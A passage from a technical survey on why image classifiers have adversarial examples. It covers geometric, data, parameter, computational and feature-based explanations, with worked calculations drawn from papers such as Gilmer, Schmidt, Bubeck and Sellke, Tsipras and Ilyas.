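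A network with a single bad coefficient can be extremely accurate and still fragile. Suppose 499 coefficients equal 0.8 and one equals 2. The network mislabels a point on the inner sphere only if the axis with coefficient 2 accounts for more than a sixth of the point's squared length. For a random point, that axis's average share is 1/500, and the chance that it reaches a sixth is below one in 10²⁰. But an attacker can make the network mislabel a typical point by moving it less than 0.4.

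When many coefficients are wrong, their effects mostly cancel on a random point, and accuracy depends mainly on their average. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

Gilmer and colleagues trained this network in three ways:

- **Unlimited data.** With the same 50 million points as the ReLU network, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. The network was perfect and had no adversarial examples on the spheres.
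- **A million points.** The network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. From the coefficients, Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. They also plotted the coefficients of a network with 394 wrong ones and an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹.
- **A perfect start.** They set all the coefficients to correct values and then trained as usual. The average loss, the quantity that training minimises, went down. The loss on the worst inputs went up, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

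The first two runs support a learning-level cause, since more data removed the fragility. The third run supports a method-level cause. The network already had a perfect solution, and training moved it away from that solution because the average loss rewards confident answers on typical points and gives almost no weight to extremely rare errors. More training might have brought it back to a perfect solution, since the run with unlimited data did end in one.

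Architecture also mattered, since the ReLU network remained fragile after training on 50 million points, whereas the quadratic network became perfect. This is weak evidence against ReLU units in general. The quadratic network's boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, which is the kind of boundary this task needs, and nobody knows the corresponding shape for photographs.

A network can also be too small to be robust even when it is large enough to be almost perfectly accurate. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has only half the units it needs for a perfect boundary, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

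Changing the learning method can reduce the amount of data required. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest number of points. The method works because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. That distance is about 1.41 for two inner points and 1.84 for two outer points, and a small perturbation cannot remove the difference.

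### Errors under random noise

Photographs do not lie on uniform spheres, but random noise added to a photograph has a known distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to bring the argument to real image classifiers. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of one image that the classifier gets wrong. If the nearby boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

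σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.23. The formula does not include the dimension, but the length of the noise depends on it. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54, so a 1% error rate under this noise implies an error more than 20 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy is. Earlier theory, including *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), had already linked these two distances for nearly flat boundaries.

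Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran an attack to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

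Individual images can deviate much more from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" predicted an error with that label at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that could produce any label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise implies that at least half of the noisy copies themselves lie within σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. Ford and colleagues measured these distances for five networks and found them close to this limit.

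The guarantee does not extend to the clean image at the centre of the noise. A classifier could be wrong on exactly those points more than 5.54 away from a certain CIFAR-10 picture. At σ = 0.1 it would get about half of the noisy copies wrong, and the other half would lie close to an error, but the clean picture would be 5.54 from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues had to measure real networks to establish that they do not behave like this.

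### Why random testing can miss the danger

If errors under noise reveal adversarial examples, it is tempting to test a classifier's robustness by adding noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain why such a test can give false reassurance. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an input and the tester tries random perturbations of length up to δ. In n dimensions, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

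½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about one in ten million for perturbations up to ten times as long as the shortest successful one, and about 3 in 10²⁸ for perturbations up to five times as long.

Sutton and colleagues ran the comparison on trained networks. They used a gradient attack to find a small perturbation that changed the network's answer. For the images where this worked, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 and 10 times as long. For the three smaller datasets, they trained networks on pairs of classes, and the table gives the median over several pairs. All results are for images outside the training set.

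| Dataset | Images the attack could change | Of these, changed by noise up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 network | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

An image counts as changed by noise if even one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the answer, so noise is a very inefficient way to find these errors. It still succeeded far more often than the formula for a flat boundary allows. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the length, 2,000 attempts with a one in ten million chance each should have changed about 0.02% of images, but they changed 41%. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack overestimated how far away the boundaries are. An overestimate of only a factor of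 two would be enough, because it would raise the limit for a single attempt from one in ten million to about 1%.

The theory also shows that a gap between classes can make inputs look stable. Sutton and colleagues consider two classes that each fill half of an n-dimensional ball, with the flat faces turned towards each other and the boundary halfway between them. When n is large, nearly all points lie close to the flat faces. If the faces touch, the probability that a random perturbation changes the label does not shrink to zero as n grows. If there is a fixed gap between the faces, that probability shrinks exponentially with n because random steps make so little progress towards the boundary, but an attacker still needs only a step slightly longer than half the gap.

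Ford and colleagues still recommend noise as a check on proposed defences. The two positions are compatible. In their worked example, the noise is 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error, and they estimate that distance from the error rate under this noise instead of waiting for noise of the attack's size to cause an error. Several published defences, including JPEG compression of the input, had appeared to work only because they kept attacks from finding a usable gradient. Ford and colleagues found that none of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

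### Whether resistance to noise carries over

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have the same source, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that each kind of training helped with the other problem, though training on noise helped less against attacks than adversarial training did. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved resistance to random perturbations as well, but methods designed for random perturbations left models less resistant to attacks. Sutton and colleagues likewise found that training with large noise barely reduced their networks' susceptibility to attack and made them much less accurate. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) mentions a method based on random perturbations that left robustness to the worst perturbation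 near zero.

The flat-boundary formula is consistent with most of this. Suppose training on noise raises the noise level at which a CIFAR-10 network makes 1% errors from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.4. The distance to the nearest error then grows from 0.23 to 0.93. But an attacker who may change every value by up to 8 brightness steps, a common limit in tests, can create a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.7. Robust accuracy at that limit could therefore remain near zero even though the boundary is four times as far away.

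Results for other kinds of image damage are mixed. On pictures with severely reduced contrast, Ford and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 85% for an ordinary one. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concludes that they are, and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports that resistance to attacks does not imply resistance to common corruptions. However, *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit improved accuracy on every type of corruption tested on CIFAR-10. The geometric argument does not settle the matter, because it concerns noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, while fog and low contrast change all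 the pixels in a coordinated way.

### Images are not uniform spheres

The two-spheres theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, and real images are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, raises this objection and concludes that the sphere result is "likely not by itself" the explanation for adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives further examples of localized classes on a sphere for which a robust classifier exists.

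Gilmer and colleagues found a counterexample themselves, in the MNIST digits. A sphere has the same width in every direction, but the digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in most others. They placed a plane across the direction of greatest variation so that it cut off the 1% of images at one end. If a classifier were wrong everywhere beyond that plane and nowhere else, the mean distance from a digit to the nearest error would be 6.59. For an ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, the mean distance was 1.3. So no theorem that applies to every classifier on MNIST can explain the 1.3 by the error rate alone. The location of the errors mattered far more than their number. When the plane was placed across a direction of low variation instead, it cut off only 0.01% of images but lay at a mean distance of 0.084 from a digit.

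Later researchers looked for similar error regions in colour photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) describes a region that contains 5.94% of CIFAR-10 test images. Only 18.13% of the test images are in that region or can be moved into it by changing each colour value by at most 8 brightness steps. A classifier that was wrong only in that region would therefore fail under attack on about 18% of images, while the best robust network of the time failed on 52.96%. With a better search method, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered the 18.13% to 6.3%, barely more than the error rate, and concludes that concentration of measure is "not an important factor" in the fragility of existing classifiers on such datasets. These classifiers are hypothetical and may be impossible to learn, but they show that an error rate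 of a few percent on clean images does not force the other images to be close to errors.

Measurements on trained networks agree. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared CIFAR-10 networks that differed in architecture, accuracy and training method. The training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than test accuracy did. They also searched around each image for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible. For ordinarily trained networks, they found about 50 directions in which a change too small to notice was enough to cross the boundary. If the boundaries between the ten classes were flat, there could be at most nine such directions, because any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to all the boundaries. Ford and colleagues' flat boundary can therefore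 predict a distance fairly well, but it does not describe the whole neighbourhood of an image.

The objection is weaker against the link between noise and distance than against the link between ordinary test errors and distance, because Gaussian noise has the same shape whatever the images look like. But the reason networks make so many errors in noise remains unexplained. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images, but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

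## The argument that robust classifiers exist but cost more to learn

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, leaves the network less robust on new images than on its training images. Ford and colleagues found a similar gap with noise. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 until it withstood attacks on its training images. On new images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

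A gap of this kind suggests that the cause lies in how models learn. Theorists have studied four things that training may lack: data, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), computing time, and the freedom to enlarge a network as its training set grows.

### Training data

Schmidt and colleagues' main model has two classes, +1 and −1. The centre of class +1 is θ, a list of d numbers of typical size 1, and the centre of class −1 is −θ. An example is the centre of its class plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The noise grows with the dimension, with σ equal to a small constant times d^(1/4). With a constant of ½ and the 150,528 dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour image, the noise in each coordinate is about ten times as large as the signal.

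A learner can still become accurate from a single example. Suppose it sees one example of class +1, uses that example as a list of weights w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x, the sum of the products of their entries. For a new member of class +1, three quantities matter:

1. The signal in w and the signal in x multiply to θ·θ, which is about d.
2. The noise in w and the noise in x multiply to a random number of size about σ²√d. With σ = ½d^(1/4), this is a quarter of d. The score is therefore about four standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is almost always right.
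3. An attacker who may change every coordinate by ε moves each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights come from one noisy example, so they consist mostly of noise, and their absolute values add up to about 0.8σd.

The attack succeeds when 0.8εσ is well above 1. With d = 150,528 dimensions and ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by about 2d, while the average score is d. Nearly every input is therefore fragile, even though the attack changes each coordinate by only about a fortieth of the noise already in it.

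Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n and leaves the signal unchanged. The attack fails once n reaches the order of ε²σ², or equivalently ε²√d. In the numerical example, averaging nine examples raises robust accuracy above 99%. The gap between one example and nine is modest, but it widens as d grows.

No other learning algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and work out what n examples reveal about it:

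1. The best estimate of θ is a shrunken average of the examples. Call it z. Given only the training data, a new example of class +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred on z, and a new example of class −1 follows the same distribution centred on −z.
2. The attacker subtracts z from examples of class +1 and adds it to examples of class −1. Both classes now have the same distribution, so no classifier can beat guessing.
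3. The ℓ∞ limit permits this attack if no entry of z is larger than ε. That remains likely until n reaches the order of ε²√d/log d.

This lower bound is within a factor of log d of what averaging achieves. The attack uses one perturbation per class, which the attacker computes from the training examples without looking at the classifier. It therefore works against every classifier trained on those examples, which may be one reason adversarial examples transfer between networks. Schmidt and colleagues proved the gap only for ℓ∞ perturbations, but *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the result to other ℓp norms.

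#### A nonlinearity that removes the gap

The extra data is not always necessary. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every input value is +1 or −1. Class +1 has a fixed pattern of d values, and class −1 has the opposite pattern. Each value in an example matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ = c/d^(1/4) for a constant c. With d = 784 and c = 1, about 69% of the values match. One training example is again enough to learn an accurate classifier.

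Linear classifiers have the same problem here as in the Gaussian model. Even with the true class pattern as its weights, a linear classifier gets an average score of 2τd, and an attacker can lower that score by εd. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier is robust once ε exceeds 3τ, and that for smaller ε, learning a robust one again takes many more examples. But if the classifier first replaces every value of zero or more with +1 and every negative value with −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough to learn a robust classifier for every ε below 1.

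MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so thresholding should help there too. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network then needed far fewer images to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it was nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best networks of the time. This robustness is unlikely to be only an illusion caused by flattened gradients, which had misled earlier researchers, because the layer blocks every change to a fully black pixel up to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, whose colours take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

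So replacing one component removed much of the fragility on one dataset and none on another. The original MNIST network could also have learned the thresholds itself, given enough images. Building them in reduced the amount of data needed because it supplied knowledge about the images in advance.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of ordinary accuracy. Only SVHN was large enough to show ordinary accuracy levelling off, and it levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

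#### Exact calculations

Schmidt and colleagues' theorems leave constant factors unspecified. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calculates the robust error of linear classifiers exactly, in the limit where the sample size n and dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio. The error is given by two-dimensional integrals, for both ordinary and robust training. The result is informative only if the attacker's budget shrinks with dimension at one particular rate, because in the limit the attacker can flip every label if the budget shrinks more slowly and has no effect if it shrinks faster. Whether high dimension makes linear classifiers fragile therefore depends on how the perturbation size changes with dimension.

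*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) extends exact analysis to the training process by deriving how a model changes during adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network.

### Parameters

Under a classical rule, a model needs about as many parameters as it has data points to fit. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting the data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the data.

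The Lipschitz constant L measures a function's smoothness as the greatest factor by which the function can amplify a change in its input. If a classifier's boundary lies where its output is 0, any input on which it outputs 1 is at least 1/L from the boundary.

The theorem also involves label noise. Suppose someone flips 10% of a set of ±1 labels at random. Even the best possible predictor then has an average squared error of 0.36, because it cannot know which labels are flipped. Call this unavoidable error σ² (σ now describes the labels, not the inputs). A model whose training error is below σ² has memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke show that if the training error is at most σ² − ε, where ε is now the margin below the noise level, then with high probability L is at least of order

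(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples, p is the number of parameters, and inputs have a typical length of about 1. Keeping L constant therefore takes about nd parameters.

The theorem requires isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure behind the task-level theorems. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. In the simplest case, with random ±1 labels that the model must fit exactly, the argument runs as follows:

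1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Its values cluster so tightly that it cannot often equal both +1 and −1. For at least one of these values, the probability of taking it on a random input is below about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur many times among n examples, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most exp(p − nd/L²).
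4. Unless p is at least about nd/L², this chance is negligible. Solving for L gives √(nd/p).

A smooth fit does exist if the model is large enough. Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a smooth bump of height +1 or −1 on every training point. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap, and storing n points in d dimensions with their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. But this function doesn't generalize, because a new random point is far from every bump and the output there is zero. A model needs nd parameters for a smooth fit, but that many parameters are not sufficient for a robust and accurate classifier. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a result of Bombari and colleagues that one type of model, random features, stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

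#### A calculation, and the question of dimension

MNIST has 60,000 training images (n) with 784 pixels each (d), so nd is about 47 million. For a network with 200,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is about 15. If the unspecified factors were all 1, no network of this size could guarantee that an input is farther from the boundary than about a fifteenth of the input's length.

However, those factors are not close to 1. Peter proves a version of the law with every constant written out, and the leading constant is 1/512. For the same network, it guarantees only that L is above some number smaller than 0.03, which is true of any useful classifier. Peter did not try to make the constants sharp, but the theorem still establishes how the requirement grows without determining how many parameters a given network needs.

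The right value of d for images is also unclear. Bubeck and Sellke suppose that images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels, and hope that the law holds with this smaller "effective dimension". The table shows how much the choice of d matters.

| Dataset | Assumed dimension | Examples × dimension | Parameters in robustly trained networks they cite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
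| MNIST, 60,000 images | 784 (pixels) | 47 million | 0.2 to 3 million |
| MNIST | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million | 0.2 to 3 million |
| ImageNet, 14 million images | 200,000 (pixel values) | 2.8 trillion | 0.1 to 1 billion |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 28 billion | 0.1 to 1 billion |
| ImageNet | 40 | 560 million | 0.1 to 1 billion |

Bubeck and Sellke cite MNIST experiments in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% near 3 million. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150 predicts about the right number of parameters. For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension roughly a hundredth of the number of pixel values, and suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because networks were about 100 times too small. But they also cite an estimate of 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would mean the networks of 2021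 were already about large enough.

Counting dimensions may not settle this, because the spread of the data also matters. A sphere of radius r in d dimensions has the same concentration as a sphere of radius 1 in d/r² dimensions, so a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.14 is equivalent to a unit sphere in about 2,000 dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke call their whole comparison "highly speculative". One of its problems is that the law concerns training error and ℓ2 distance, while the MNIST experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks.

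#### What the law leaves open

The law gives no bound when labels contain no noise, as with the two concentric spheres. For image data, Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the few percent of images that good models still get wrong as noise. They also point out that the law need not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks.

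A large Lipschitz constant also shows only that the function is steep somewhere, not that most inputs are fragile. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data and still have an exponentially small average squared slope. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) brings the law closer to fragility in the sense used here by studying the average distance to the decision boundary. In Peter's summary, if a classifier fits n examples and comes from a finite set of exp(p) classifiers, with p at least n, then its average distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d). For smoothly parametrised classifiers, the paper concludes that about nd parameters are necessary for low training error together with confident, stable predictions, and calls this "a structural constraint imposed by geometry and probability". In the terms used here, that constraint is learning-level, since a larger model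 can satisfy it.

The factor d comes entirely from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops that assumption, and Peter reports two bounds that hold without it. One is proportional to √(n/p), so about n parameters could be enough. The other is proportional to n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so it imposes almost no constraint.

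The searches for error regions in CIFAR-10 found little sign that the images as a whole are concentrated, but they do not rule out the law. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers mixtures whose components are each concentrated, even if the whole is not. Such a mixture can contain a region that hardly grows when expanded, because the region can consist of whole components.

Other recent extensions relax the remaining assumptions:

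- Bubeck and Sellke require weights of moderate size, and they construct three-layer networks with huge weights that break the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that two-layer networks with ReLU or similar units obey it whatever their weights, up to one logarithmic factor. Such a network needs about one unit per data point to fit smoothly.
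- Bubeck and Sellke worked mainly with squared error. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues extended the law to a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification.
- Peter extends it to data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, to mixtures whose components are concentrated to different degrees, to models with several outputs, and to examples that depend on one another in sequence.

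### Computing time

Data may be less of an obstacle than Schmidt and colleagues' result suggests. Bubeck and colleagues, in their work on computational constraints, consider a learner who knows that the true task is one of N possible tasks, each with its own robust classifier. The learner can try all N classifiers on the training data and keep the one that makes the fewest errors under attack. The number of examples this requires grows only with log N. Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task amounts to about 2^d possibilities, so about d examples are enough.

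The difficulty is the search. For d = 3,072, 2^d has 925 digits, and no computer could try that many classifiers. (Prach and Lampert's task, which needs exponentially much data, is compatible with this theorem only if it has vastly more than 2^d possibilities.)

Bubeck and colleagues built a task for which they could prove that no shortcut exists, at least for a large class of algorithms. The construction has three parts:

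1. Take two distributions of a single number, each concentrated in narrow spikes, with the spikes of one falling between the spikes of the other. Choose them so that both match the bell curve in mean, variance and many higher moments. Simple statistics then cannot tell them apart.
2. Choose a few hidden directions in d-dimensional space. Along these directions, class 0 follows one spiky distribution and class 1 follows the other. In all remaining directions, both classes are ordinary Gaussian noise.
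3. Add one more coordinate, equal to 0 for class 0 and to a small number ρ for class 1.

The extra coordinate makes the task trivial when there is no attacker. An attacker who can change inputs by a little more than ρ makes that coordinate useless, so the learner has to find the hidden directions. With unlimited time, the learner can do this from about d examples and produce a classifier that withstands much larger changes.

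The hardness proof covers algorithms in the statistical query model, which learn only from averages over the data, each known up to a small error. This model includes gradient descent and most other standard methods. Any such algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of d, even if each average is extremely precise. The proof does not cover nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new input with individual stored examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect this method to fail as well, because the distances to the two classes have nearly the same distribution.

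#### Fragility from cryptography

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction to averages with a standard assumption from cryptography. In their task, as Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) describe it in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, an input of class 0 is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. An input of class 1 is a 1 followed by a truly random string. The first bit gives the class, so an attacker sets it to 0. A robust classifier must then distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones, which is infeasible without a secret key if the generator is secure.

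Someone who holds the key can classify robustly, but Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the known efficient method tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, because it tries every possible correction. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message survives damage. In one of their tasks, an efficient classifier exists that tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits, yet no efficient algorithm can learn any classifier that does better than guessing under attack. This result assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

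Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run in practice, so better training would not help.

#### How artificial the hard tasks are

These tasks all combine an easy cue that an attacker can erase with a second cue that the designers hid. Photographs are different, since a person can easily recognize the dog in an altered picture. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether learning a robust classifier is also hard on natural data, and add that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

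Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that natural tasks are hard in this sense. They prove a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task yields one-way functions, and so a form of encryption. They would find it very surprising if sorting pictures yielded encryption. Their "optimistic" reading is that where a robust classifier for a natural task exists, there is also an efficient way to learn it, which researchers haven't found yet. The converse uses a strict definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Milder hardness, such as training that is possible but takes a million times more computation than is practical, need not yield any cryptography.

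Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is evidence against the strict kind of computational hardness. It reached 47% accuracy under attack, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Ordinary methods can therefore learn some robust information from those images, so computational hardness could explain at most the robust accuracy that is still missing.

### A fixed architecture

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that, for certain tasks, every ReLU network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable once the dataset is large enough. A larger network would be both accurate and stable. Their proof needs only two input dimensions, so the result does not depend on high dimension.

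In their tasks, only the first coordinate determines the true label, which alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that get narrower as that coordinate approaches zero. Training points lie well inside the stripes. The second coordinate is 0 in stripes with one label and a tiny number δ in stripes with the other.

1. A small network can classify every training and test point correctly by reading the second coordinate.
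2. An attacker can change that coordinate by δ, which puts all the points on a single line where only the stripes matter.
3. Along any line, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, and the sizes of its layers limit how many pieces there can be. The network can therefore alternate between labels only a limited number of times.
4. Once the data cover more stripes than that, every network of this size is wrong at some points on the line, and those points lie within δ of training or test points.

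Adversarial training cannot help, because step 3 holds for every setting of the weights. Adding data makes the problem worse, because the data then covers more stripes. The stable network avoids the problem by having enough pieces for all the stripes, so its size depends on the dataset.

The theorem is a long way from practical networks. The amount of data it requires depends on the product of the layer sizes raised to the power 3/2. For Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, this is about a billion points times an unspecified constant. For eight such layers it would be about 10³⁶ points times the constant. Even if the constant were 1, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples for only 100 of a trillion points with the two-layer network, which is far from input fragility. The distance within which the larger network is guaranteed to be stable also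 shrinks with the fourth power of the dataset's size.

Still, the network in this construction succeeds by using a cue that predicts the label well but is easy to alter, and the same thing could happen at ordinary scales. Bastounis and colleagues regard reliance on such a cue as the root cause of the instability.

They also prove that a good network can exist even when no algorithm can compute it. For some training sets, a network that fits the data exists, but no algorithm that reads the data to finite precision can reliably find its outputs, even on the training points. A randomized algorithm succeeds with probability at most about one half. Higham suggests looking for an assumption to break whenever a theorem of this kind seems to rule out robustness. In the instability theorem, that assumption is the fixed architecture, which engineers already break when they build larger networks for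 larger datasets.

### What should happen as resources grow

More training data should narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, the amount required grows with the square of the perturbation size, so doubling the perturbation size requires about four times as many examples. Extra parameters don't help in that model because they add no information about the classes.

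If the training set grows but the network does not, the network should eventually be unable to fit its data robustly. Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant doubles when a network of fixed size fits four times as many noisy examples. The number of parameters therefore has to grow with the data, roughly in proportion to the number of examples times the effective dimension. More parameters also require more computation, but computation alone should help only where the data already determine a robust classifier and a longer search can find it.

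Robust accuracy might instead level off well below ordinary accuracy even as all these resources keep growing. That would suggest that the task itself limits robust accuracy, that finding a robust classifier is as hard as in the cryptographic tasks, or that robustness conflicts with accuracy, as in a model by Tsipras and colleagues where robustness lowers accuracy even with unlimited data.

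## The argument that data contain predictive but fragile patterns

A network may be fragile because it lacks the data, parameters or computing time to find a robust solution, but it may also be fragile because it has learned its task well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the labels of new images but can be reversed by a small perturbation. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. An attacker can then alter the patterns to make the network misclassify an image.

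### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described a simple task in which this happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- The first number equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d numbers is ηy plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

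With d = 3,072, η is 0.054, and the sign of any one weak number matches the label 52% of the time. Averaging all the weak numbers leaves the signal at ηy but shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√d. The signal is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the first number alone.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 2η, or 0.11, can subtract 2ηy from each weak number, which turns its signal from ηy into −ηy. Accuracy then drops to 0.1%, because the average almost always has the wrong sign. Each change is about a ninth the size of the noise, but all the changes push the average in the same direction. The first number is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.11 can't flip its sign.

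In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, a similar attack worked because the classifier had been trained on too few examples. Here the averaging classifier has no estimation error, so more data cannot help.

A more sophisticated classifier cannot help either. After the attack, an input whose first number is right looks exactly like an ordinary input of the opposite class whose first number is wrong. Inputs with a wrong first number make up 5% of the ordinary data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it must give the label indicated by the weak numbers at least four-fifths of the time. It does the same on the attacked inputs, where the weak numbers indicate the wrong class, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 96% accuracy the limit is 76%, while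 a classifier that uses only the first number gets 95% with or without an attack.

The training objective determines which of these classifiers a learner finds. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with η slightly larger, a linear support vector machine trained for ordinary accuracy on unlimited data has over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. When trained against the attack instead, it gives the weakly predictive features no weight and reaches 95% on both measures.

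They saw the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

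### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turn this into general definitions. A feature is any function f that maps an input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1:

- A feature is **useful** if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
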